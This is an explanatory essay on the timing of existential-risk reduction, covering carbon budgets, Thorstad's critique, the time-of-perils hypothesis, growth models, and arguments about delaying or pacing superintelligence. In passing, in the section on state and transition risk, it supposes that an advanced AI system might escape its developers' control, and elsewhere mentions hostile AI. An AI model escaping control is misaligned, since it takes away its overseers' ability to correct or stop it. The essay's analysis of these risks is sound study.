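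Rivalry between great powers could both speed up work on a weapon and delay a treaty to control it. A crisis may also lower the threshold by leaving society less able to cope. In the last case above, halving the threshold would reduce the eight years to less than three.

These losses matter far more when time is short. A ten-year interruption would matter little for the slow risk, which leaves 134 years to start, but would use up more than a third of the 26 years left by the fast one. Some crises shorten lead times instead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments paid companies to make vaccines before trials had shown that they worked, so doses were ready much sooner than usual.

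### Carbon budgets

Climate policy has a deadline of this kind called a carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a given temperature. A budget makes sense because warming depends mainly on the total amount emitted, and much less on when.

Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026) reports the latest carbon budgets from the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists. For an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, the world could emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2027. The world is expected to emit a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, and at that rate the budget would last less than four years.

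Emissions can't drop to zero overnight, because power stations, steelworks and vehicles last for years or decades. A steady decline to zero releases half as much carbon dioxide as constant emissions over the same period, so the world would have twice as long to reach zero for the same total emissions. The last two columns below are calculated from the project's figures.

| Limit | Budget from 2027, billion tonnes | Years at current emissions | Years to reach zero, starting in 2027 | Years to reach zero, starting in 2032 |
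|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 150 | under 4 | 7 | too late |
| 1.7 °C | 510 | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| 2 °C | 1,035 | 24 | 48 | 38 |

Five years of delay therefore shortens the time available for the decline by ten years. That might be manageable for the 2 °C limit, but for 1.7 °C it would mean closing many power stations and factories long before they wore out.

Scientists keep revising the budgets. A year earlier, the Global Carbon Project (2025) had put the budget for 1.5 °C at 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. It has since fallen by only 20 billion tonnes, less than half of a year's emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, unchanged from the previous year because a new assessment found that human-caused warming had increased less than expected. In both cases, the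 extra time came from revised estimates rather than lower emissions.

The deadline also depends on how much risk people will accept. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, the same source gives a budget of 30 billion tonnes, which would run out during 2026, while the budget for a 50% chance would last until 2029.

In practice the world has already missed this deadline. According to Eos, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has for the first time called staying below 1.5 °C of warming impossible, after previously calling it unlikely. The aim now is to limit the overshoot and bring temperatures back down. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8 °C on UNEP's lowest-overshoot path. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but countries' current pledges would cut them by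 only 11% to 15%.

Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) puts the necessary emissions cuts at 6% a year until 2035. If emissions stayed at their 2025 level until the end of 2030, they would then have to fall by about 11% a year to reach the same level in 2035. The world would still have emitted more in total, so warming would peak higher.

UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level total about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who co-wrote another UNEP report on overshoot, told Fortune (2026) that five years of delay would add at least that much.

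Reversing the warming caused by delay would be very expensive. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, estimates that reversing each 0.1 °C of overshoot would require permanently removing about five years of current emissions from the air. Returning to 1.5 °C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, and UNEP is uncertain whether removal on that scale is possible. Some damage, such as the loss of ice sheets, might not reverse even if temperatures fell.

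In 2026, an energy squeeze linked to the conflict in Iran reduced oil use, and fossil fuel emissions fell by 0.4%. But total emissions still rose, mainly because of fires in drained peatlands and damage to forests in equatorial Asia, according to ZDFheute's *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the research, said that a reduction due partly to geopolitical shocks was not a lasting solution. Over the longer term, forests and oceans are absorbing carbon dioxide less effectively, so more of each tonne emitted stays in the air, according to Down To Earth's *World has only 4 years of carbon space left* (2025).

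Warming itself also seems to have sped up. Portfolio cites an analysis by Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf, who removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and changes in the sun. They found that the world warmed by about 0.35 °C per decade over the last ten years, compared with about 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s. Human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C in 2025. It would reach 2 °C about 31 years later at the older rate, or about 18 years later at the newer one.

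None of these limits marks the point of an existential catastrophe, and Ord doubts that even far greater warming would cause one directly. The 1.5 °C limit is a political target, and harm increases gradually as warming passes it. Emissions cuts would still help after the target is missed, because each additional 0.1 °C does more damage. The physical thresholds of ice sheets and ocean currents are closer to true deadlines, but they are much less certain.

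### Thorstad's objection

A world that survives one dangerous century may face another just as dangerous. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and a later version, *High risk, low reward*, that this greatly reduces the value of lowering risk now.

Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

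V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries.

Now suppose people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, but can't affect later risks. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Those who survive gain the present century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. Multiplying the two gives the value of the reduction:

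f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, while halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching a future worth fifty. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century.

Removing one of five simultaneous risks is worth less while the other four remain, and Thorstad's objection applies similar reasoning to successive centuries. The risk in later centuries also affects how much delay matters. With the constant hazard above, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by half a percentage point. If every later century carries a 20% risk, that is equivalent to losing about two and a half years of human existence. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, the loss is about five centuries.

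Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. A tenth of a century of life for all of humanity is still a large benefit, and he accepts that some projects may be worth their cost for people alive today.

The result changes somewhat if later centuries are better than this one. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Under this second assumption, the same relative cut to a 0.2% risk would be worth almost 50,000 centuries, so high risk lowers the value of mitigation even more when later centuries are expected to be better.

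*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the argument to a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by a relative 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and left out all other causes of extinction. At the highest of their three estimates of biological risk, the programme would save a year of life for no more than $5.

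Thorstad then includes a total extinction risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the programme works only this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. But with a total risk of 1% per century, a programme limited to this century would cost at most about $50. The comparison with health charities therefore depends on what happens after the programme ends.

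Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed that humanity could otherwise last a billion years. If risk were constant, it would have to be below two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century. This objection is much weaker if the risk will soon become very low anyway.

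### The time of perils

The main reply to Thorstad is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, technology has given people the power to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it, but if they survive the next few centuries, the risk will fall and stay low.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries with a risk of r in each, after which the risk falls to s. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

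f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, and is never more than f × v. The second is the greater chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, in centuries of human existence:

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
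|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(At one point the text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16, as in the table.)

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to make a great effort to survive Saturday if the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life would follow. But if the danger lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever happens on Saturday, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

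Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a lasting fall in risk. One is that humanity will become wiser. He finds this too vague, and doubts that the improvements people usually have in mind would be large enough. For example, greater unity would lead governments to consider the safety of the whole world instead of only their own citizens. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, this could make safety at most 20 times as important.

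Another reason, from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that societies should spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose. Risk might rise at first and then fall towards zero, as some kinds of pollution have in rich countries. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about existential risk are thinking of new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a method for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also steer one towards it. Countries may also spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

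The third reason is that people might settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at only about one in 10,000 this century. Settlements within the solar system would give much less protection from an engineered disease or a hostile AI, and settlements around distant stars are probably thousands of years away. Thorstad leaves aside the further possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

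These objections don't refute the hypothesis, but they leave it unproven. Thorstad called it "probably false" in 2022, and in the later version he finds the arguments for it inconclusive. Even a modest probability that it is true makes reducing risk now much more valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, with a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after two centuries and a 90% chance that it never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries on average, compared with 0.1 if the risk is certain to stay high. But nearly all of this value depends on the 10% figure, which nobody has a reliable way to estimate.

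If the hypothesis is true, shortening the dangerous period could be worth far more than making one century safer. With a risk of 0.01% per century afterward, shortening the period from five centuries to two would add more than 3,000 centuries to the expected value of the future, while cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add 82. It is much harder to say what would shorten the period, including whether faster technological progress would help.

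### How long does the protection last?

Thorstad mostly considers actions that affect risk for exactly one century. He also finds that permanently cutting a risk of 20% per century by a tenth would be worth only about 0.56 centuries. Few actions have effects that last exactly a century or for ever. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model by measuring time in years and letting effects last for any period. A law might reduce risk for five years until a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

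In one example, humanity can last at most 10,000 years, and the risk of extinction is about 0.22% a year for the first century, or 20% in total, then 0.01% a year. Without any action, humanity's expected future is about 5,117 years. Halving the risk for the first five years adds 28.6 years. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year permanently, the same action would add only about 2.5 years.

Muñoz Morán also calculates the benefit of a much smaller reduction, lowering the risk by a ten-thousandth of its current level. The table gives the results in days of human existence.

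| How long the effect lasts | Risk stays high | Risk falls after a time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 days | 0.6 days |
| 5 years | 0.2 days | 3 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days |

The value of reducing a risk grows roughly in proportion to how long the reduction lasts, up to about 50 years. Further years add less because, if the risk stays high, humanity may not survive long enough to benefit, and if it falls, the later years of protection cover a period that was already fairly safe. A second dangerous period would lower the value of a short-lived reduction by about a fifth, so mitigation can be worthwhile even if the time of perils isn't the last one.

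Muñoz Morán thinks the effects of work to reduce risk are unlikely to last longer than 50 years, because political and technological changes would weaken them. Someone else might also have taken the same action later. If a government bans a dangerous experiment that it would otherwise have banned five years later, the early ban makes only five years' difference, even if it stays in force for a century. The 50-year limit is a guess, but it is a reason to doubt estimates that assume a programme started today will still be reducing risk in a thousand years.

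In the model, every action works immediately. Adding a lead time of 20 years to the 28.6-year example would make little difference, since the five years of protection would still fall within the dangerous century. If the protection began after that century, it would be worth only a little over one year. So even without a threshold, a temporary measure has a deadline, which is the end of the dangerous period.

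When a hazard is rising, temporary protection can also come too soon. In the earlier example, where the hazard grows by 5% a year, halving it for only ten years would prevent about 0.15 percentage points of risk in the first decade and 1.07 in the last. A measure that took effect immediately would therefore prevent the most risk if people waited 40 years to use it, but work on one with a 40-year lead time would have to start now.

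## Does slowing the development of one danger reduce total risk?

Governments can try to protect people from a dangerous technology or delay its arrival. Whether a delay lowers total existential risk depends on how people use the extra time and on what other dangers the world faces in the meantime.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, while transition risk comes from making a change, such as developing a new technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) takes the distinction from a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, who calls transition risk "step risk". While rival powers keep nuclear weapons ready to fire, each year brings another chance of war, so twenty years are roughly twice as dangerous as ten. A single risky experiment, however, is as dangerous next year as in ten years, unless people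 learn to do it more safely in the meantime.

Delay prolongs exposure to existing state risks, and it lowers a transition risk only if somebody uses the time to make the transition safer. For example, postponing a dangerous laboratory experiment for a year reduces the danger if the laboratory builds better containment in the meantime, but not if it then runs the experiment exactly as it would have before.

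Many technologies bring both kinds of risk. An advanced AI system might escape control when its developers first run it, and a world with thousands of such systems might stay dangerous for as long as they operate.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. They start with state risk alone. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and progress takes the world through each level once. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative hazard, X, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). The same total can be added up by level instead of by year:

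X = the sum, over all levels, of hazard at that level × time spent there

Faster progress cuts the time spent at each level and leaves the hazard at each level unchanged, so X falls.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 0.1% a year at today's level of technology and 0.3% a year at the next, and that the world then becomes safe. At the original speed of development, each level lasts a century.

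| Chance of catastrophe within | 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 9.5% | 33% | 33% |
| Twice the speed | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| No further progress | 9.5% | 18% | 63% |

Doubling the speed looks like a mistake for the first century, because the more dangerous level arrives fifty years sooner. The benefit comes later, because safety arrives a hundred years sooner. Stopping altogether looks best or joint best for two centuries, but the hazard never ends. After 400 years, the total risk from stopping equals that of the original path, and if the stop lasts forever, catastrophe is certain.

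Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the past century again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

All this assumes that the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. If it doesn't, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any steady speed, unless a permanent acceleration makes X finite. But speed can still affect when the catastrophe comes. A world that stagnated at a hazard of 0.1% a year would last 1,000 years on average, while one that progressed quickly to a permanent hazard of 0.5% a year would last little more than 200. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a case of this kind, in which advanced AI runs the economy and does nothing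 to reduce existential risk. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises steadily as the economy grows, and sooner if growth is faster.

The result also assumes that the change of pace lasts, so it doesn't cover a pause after which people catch up. In the example, suppose the world stays at today's level for an extra twenty years and then passes through the next level in eighty, reaching safety on the original date. Twenty years at a risk of 0.1% a year replace twenty at 0.3%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 33% to about 30%. If the delay also postponed safety by twenty years, the chance would rise to about 34%. So even when all the danger is state risk, the effect of slowing a dangerous technology depends on whether doing so also delays whatever would end the danger.

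### Safety that improves on its own schedule

The argument fails if safety depends partly on something that technological progress doesn't speed up. Treaties, for example, may take diplomats twenty years to negotiate however fast the laboratories work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple example of this. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time and a larger k means faster growth. The hazard is proportional to technology, but safety policy improves with time and multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^(−2). The hazard at time t is therefore:

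(1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2) = (1 + t)^(k−2)

If k is below 1, the sum of this hazard over all future time is 1/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

| k | Cumulative hazard | Chance of never suffering a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2% |
| 1 | infinite | 0 |
| 1.5 | infinite | 0 |

With k at 1.5, the hazard still falls towards zero, but too slowly for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. Stagnation made catastrophe certain in the previous model, but it is now the safest path in the table because safety keeps improving while technology does not advance.

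Both models are extreme. In the first, everything that affects safety speeds up with technology, and in the second, the policies that reduce the hazard don't speed up at all. Vaccines and disease monitoring probably improve faster when science advances faster, but trust between governments probably doesn't.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their main result applies only to speeding up all technologies together. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might lower pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of research would. Slowing one danger usually means this kind of targeted policy, and the general case for growth is not an argument against it.

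### Risk from development itself

If the danger comes from making discoveries, the effect of speed on total risk depends on how the hazard grows with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time a given stretch of progress takes, so the hazard incurred over that stretch changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

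| ζ | Hazard over the same progress at double speed | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | halves | pure state risk |
| 0.5 | falls by 29% | faster work is somewhat more dangerous per year |
| 1 | no change | each discovery carries a fixed risk |
| 2 | doubles | rushing makes each discovery more dangerous |

When ζ is 1, slowing development doesn't reduce total risk, just as pulling the trigger more slowly doesn't help in Russian roulette. A player can survive by stopping, and stagnation is likewise the safest course if all the risk comes from development. A value above 1 seems plausible when people need time to learn from one experiment before trying the next. It would also make catching up after a pause more dangerous. McAleese mentions the danger of a hardware overhang, in which cheap computing power accumulates while AI development is held back and could allow sudden progress afterwards.

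When state risk and transition risk are both present, the safest speed may lie between stopping and going as fast as possible. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, the safest growth rate may be finite if rushing makes experiments more dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

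2PM then argues that slowing progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, but this doesn't follow from the passage. If the safest growth rate were 1% a year and the actual rate were 2%, slowing to 1% would reduce risk, even though stopping growth completely might increase it. The passage is an argument against permanent stagnation, which few people propose.

### Does growth make people choose safety?

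Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other main argument is economic. They imagine a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Better technology raises the hazard, but the planner can lower it by banning risky methods or paying for protection. In their illustration, doubling technology doubles the hazard if policy stays the same, and halving the share of potential output that people consume cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its old level of consumption would be consuming half its previous share of potential output, so its hazard would halve.

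A poor society has urgent uses for its money, so the planner at first accepts the new risks. Growing wealth then leads the planner to spend more on safety, as in Aschenbrenner's argument that the time of perils will end. The hazard therefore rises and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Expecting faster growth can also make the planner more careful today, because faster growth makes the future more valuable.

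The fall in risk depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the illustration γ is 1.5, so doubling someone's consumption makes another dollar worth only about 35% as much to them. If γ were 1 or less, the hazard would fall too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe would be certain even with the best policy. Growth can also be too slow. With the paper's figures, if technology grew in proportion to the fourth power of time, people would never get rich fast enough to have a chance of lasting survival.

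Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard at about 0.1% a year. In their model, the hazard peaks roughly 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving permanently. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, mainly by skipping ten years of risk at today's level.

However, over 90% of the remaining hazard in this illustration comes after the peak. The hazard then falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Most of the benefit therefore depends on governments choosing the right level of safety for centuries.

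Optimal policy can also make acceleration safer when the danger comes from development. With the same figures, once the planner has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 5, instead of below 1. This large change relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works in this way, since it costs the same however many laboratories are active. Protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. And in the illustration the planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, so today the limit would still be 1. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this lack of early spending unappealing, and show that a small change to the model would remove it.)

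### Is real policy optimal?

Real governments probably spend much less on safety than the planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, citing Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that policy is far from optimal even for people who care little about distant generations. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is much too low for their purposes, because it leaves out regulation and work done mainly to prevent smaller disasters. But even a hundred times as much would be about 0.01% of output.

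Becoming richer may not fix the problem. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft, pointed out that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, even if their citizens already consume a lot. The model leaves out this fear because its planner has no rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the balance between speed and safety in a race to build advanced AI depends partly on market structure and institutions. A country could become much richer without changing either.

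Economic growth can reduce risk even if policy is imperfect. Rich countries regulate aircraft, medicines and reactors more strictly than they did a century ago. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology lowers risk only if a policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. This fits their model, but nobody has shown that today's policy failures are too mild or brief to meet that condition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

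### McAleese on delaying AI

McAleese applies the distinction between state and transition risk to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. Delaying its development gives researchers more time to work on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend. But delay also postpones the protection that a well-aligned superintelligence might provide against other dangers. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is large compared with the sum of the other risks, and to increase it if the AI risk is comparatively small.

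McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence created then would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point. By Ord's estimates, nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters together add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

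The comparison is closer when it includes other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and his mixed group that includes nanotechnology combine to about 8% over a century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly. McAleese considers these dangers the strongest argument for developing AI sooner. Delay still looks better by a factor of about twelve, but that result depends on the guess that research removes a whole percentage point of risk each year. If research removed only a twentieth of a point, speed would look better.

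The condition also needs to take account of how fast research is reducing the risk. A large AI risk is no reason to wait if waiting doesn't make it smaller. Suppose the other dangers carry a constant hazard, h, and a successful transition would end them all. If r is the current risk of the transition, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as:

yearly fall in r > h × (1 − r)

The right-hand side is the chance that another catastrophe happens during the year, multiplied by the chance that the transition would have gone well. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, attributes a rule like this to a 2021 paper by Binder. The table gives the best length of delay for a transition risk that starts at 50% and falls by either 10% or 1% of its current value each year, compounded continuously.

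| Other hazards per year | Delay if risk falls 10% a year | Delay if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 74 years | 512 years |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 170 years |
| 1% | 17 years | none |
| 2.5% | 9 years | none |

Slow research is a reason to wait longer when the background hazard is low, because each year of waiting still removes more risk than it adds, but it makes waiting pointless when the background hazard is high. The best delays would be longer if a successful AI removed only some of the other dangers, because people would lose less safety by waiting for it.

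### Bostrom on existing people

Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays than most in the table because he asks what would be best for people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery that might kill the patient. The disease will kill the patient if it isn't treated, and waiting for a better surgeon is also risky.

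Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching the AI immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

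A short wait might make the AI much safer, so launching at once may not be best even when the limit is high. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. The table above helps explain this. Its last row applies to existing people, since a person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in a year. For humanity's survival, only existential risks count as background hazards, and most estimates put them far below that.

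How long to wait depends more on whether someone prioritizes people alive now or humanity's long-term survival than on any disagreement about AI. Someone who thinks the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year might wait nine years under the first priority, or several decades under the second. Bostrom leaves the long-term case to future work, but notes that his earlier research found that very long delays could be justified if they lowered existential risk.

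Bostrom argues that before researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, they must guess which safety methods will work on it. Once they have one, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. He therefore expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

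The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In one version of the model, they don't know whether the system's initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and they run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. The more of these tests the system fails, the longer the pause should be. Adjusting the pause this way works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result and the unfinished system is safe enough to study. Bostrom warns that near-complete AI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

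### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

Bostrom was partly replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI. Other proposals made in 2026 would slow development rather than ban it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four options from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about AI:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all computing power going to customers
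- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
- a delay, such as nine months, before companies can use their new models for AI research
- a limit on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors judging it.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could allow an extra year or two for alignment research and testing.

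Gan points out that slowing down spreads the same advances over more months. This adds state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged, unless safety research lowers both. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If, for illustration, half of the cumulative hazard were state risk, taking twice as long with no improvement in safety would raise the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%. Safety research would then have to cut the cumulative hazard by a third to bring the chance back to 75%. A pause in which all computing power goes to customers has a similar weakness, because it leaves none for safety research.

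A limit of 1% a month would still allow about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year and 26% over 30 months. Gan finds that even this limit might be hard to meet. In a scenario with a similar limit, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. A company that devoted all its computing power to safety would need at least 17 months to meet the limit. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan extends the original 18-month deadline to 30 months. No policy could meet both the limit and the new deadline if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

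The company might succeed by working only on safety at first and then developing the AI at the original pace. In the scenario, the supply of computing power grows fourfold each year, so a company that starts a year late can match its old progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. Under a version of this policy, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is barely productive enough for the policy to work. But customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

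These results depend heavily on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in catastrophes prevented. Gan takes the scenario's figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments and assumes the rival's timeline is fixed. A real rival might slow down too if it could verify that the leader had, or speed up if it saw a chance to win.

According to a September 2026 report by the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Any monthly limit would require an estimate of the hazard, which evaluators could help produce, but a company can admit them without slowing down.

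## Which work should be done early, and which can wait?

Slowing a danger gives people more time to prepare, but some preparations are more urgent than others. Testing a remedy may go better in ten years, when people know more about the danger, but the engineers who will run the test may need to start training now. A remedy's lead time sets the latest date for starting work on it, and whether to start sooner depends on other considerations.

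### Ord on the timing of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer, and then find that AI was not the largest risk, that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. A person who started ten years later could avoid some of these mistakes.

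Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. One is course setting, which means finding out which risks and methods deserve attention. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong risk, they waste more of their careers the longer the mistake goes unnoticed. Another is self-improvement, by which Ord means a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation.

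Investing money and recruiting people early can make more work possible later. Money that earns 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 23 years. A movement can grow faster than that, and Ord thought that an hour spent building one early on could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. At 20% growth a year, this would take about 25 years. Ord expected to have roughly that long, because experts in a survey had given human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Growth slows once a movement has reached most of the people who might join, and growing too fast can change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

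The last reason for starting early is serial depth, meaning that some stages of work can't begin until others are finished, just as builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first. If research has four such stages of five years each, it will take 20 years however many people join in. If the results are needed in 25 years, someone has to start within five. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

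Ord concluded that people should leave most direct work on specific risks until later, and begin by building up resources that they can redirect once the threats become clearer. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, while early work on building up resources or directing them better could be worth ten times as much. He offered no data for either figure, but if both use later direct work as the standard, this early work could be worth a hundred times as much as early research on specific risks.

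Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or earns a new field some academic respect. One commenter wanted more exceptions, arguing that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research rather than just talk about it. The commenter added that concrete work teaches things that planning can't, and that a movement may disband before its plans pay off. The danger of disbanding is real, but it would have to be severe to change Ord's ranking. A movement with a 3% chance of collapsing each year has a 47% chance of lasting 25 years, so a hundredfold return after 25 years would still be worth 47 times the original effort on average.

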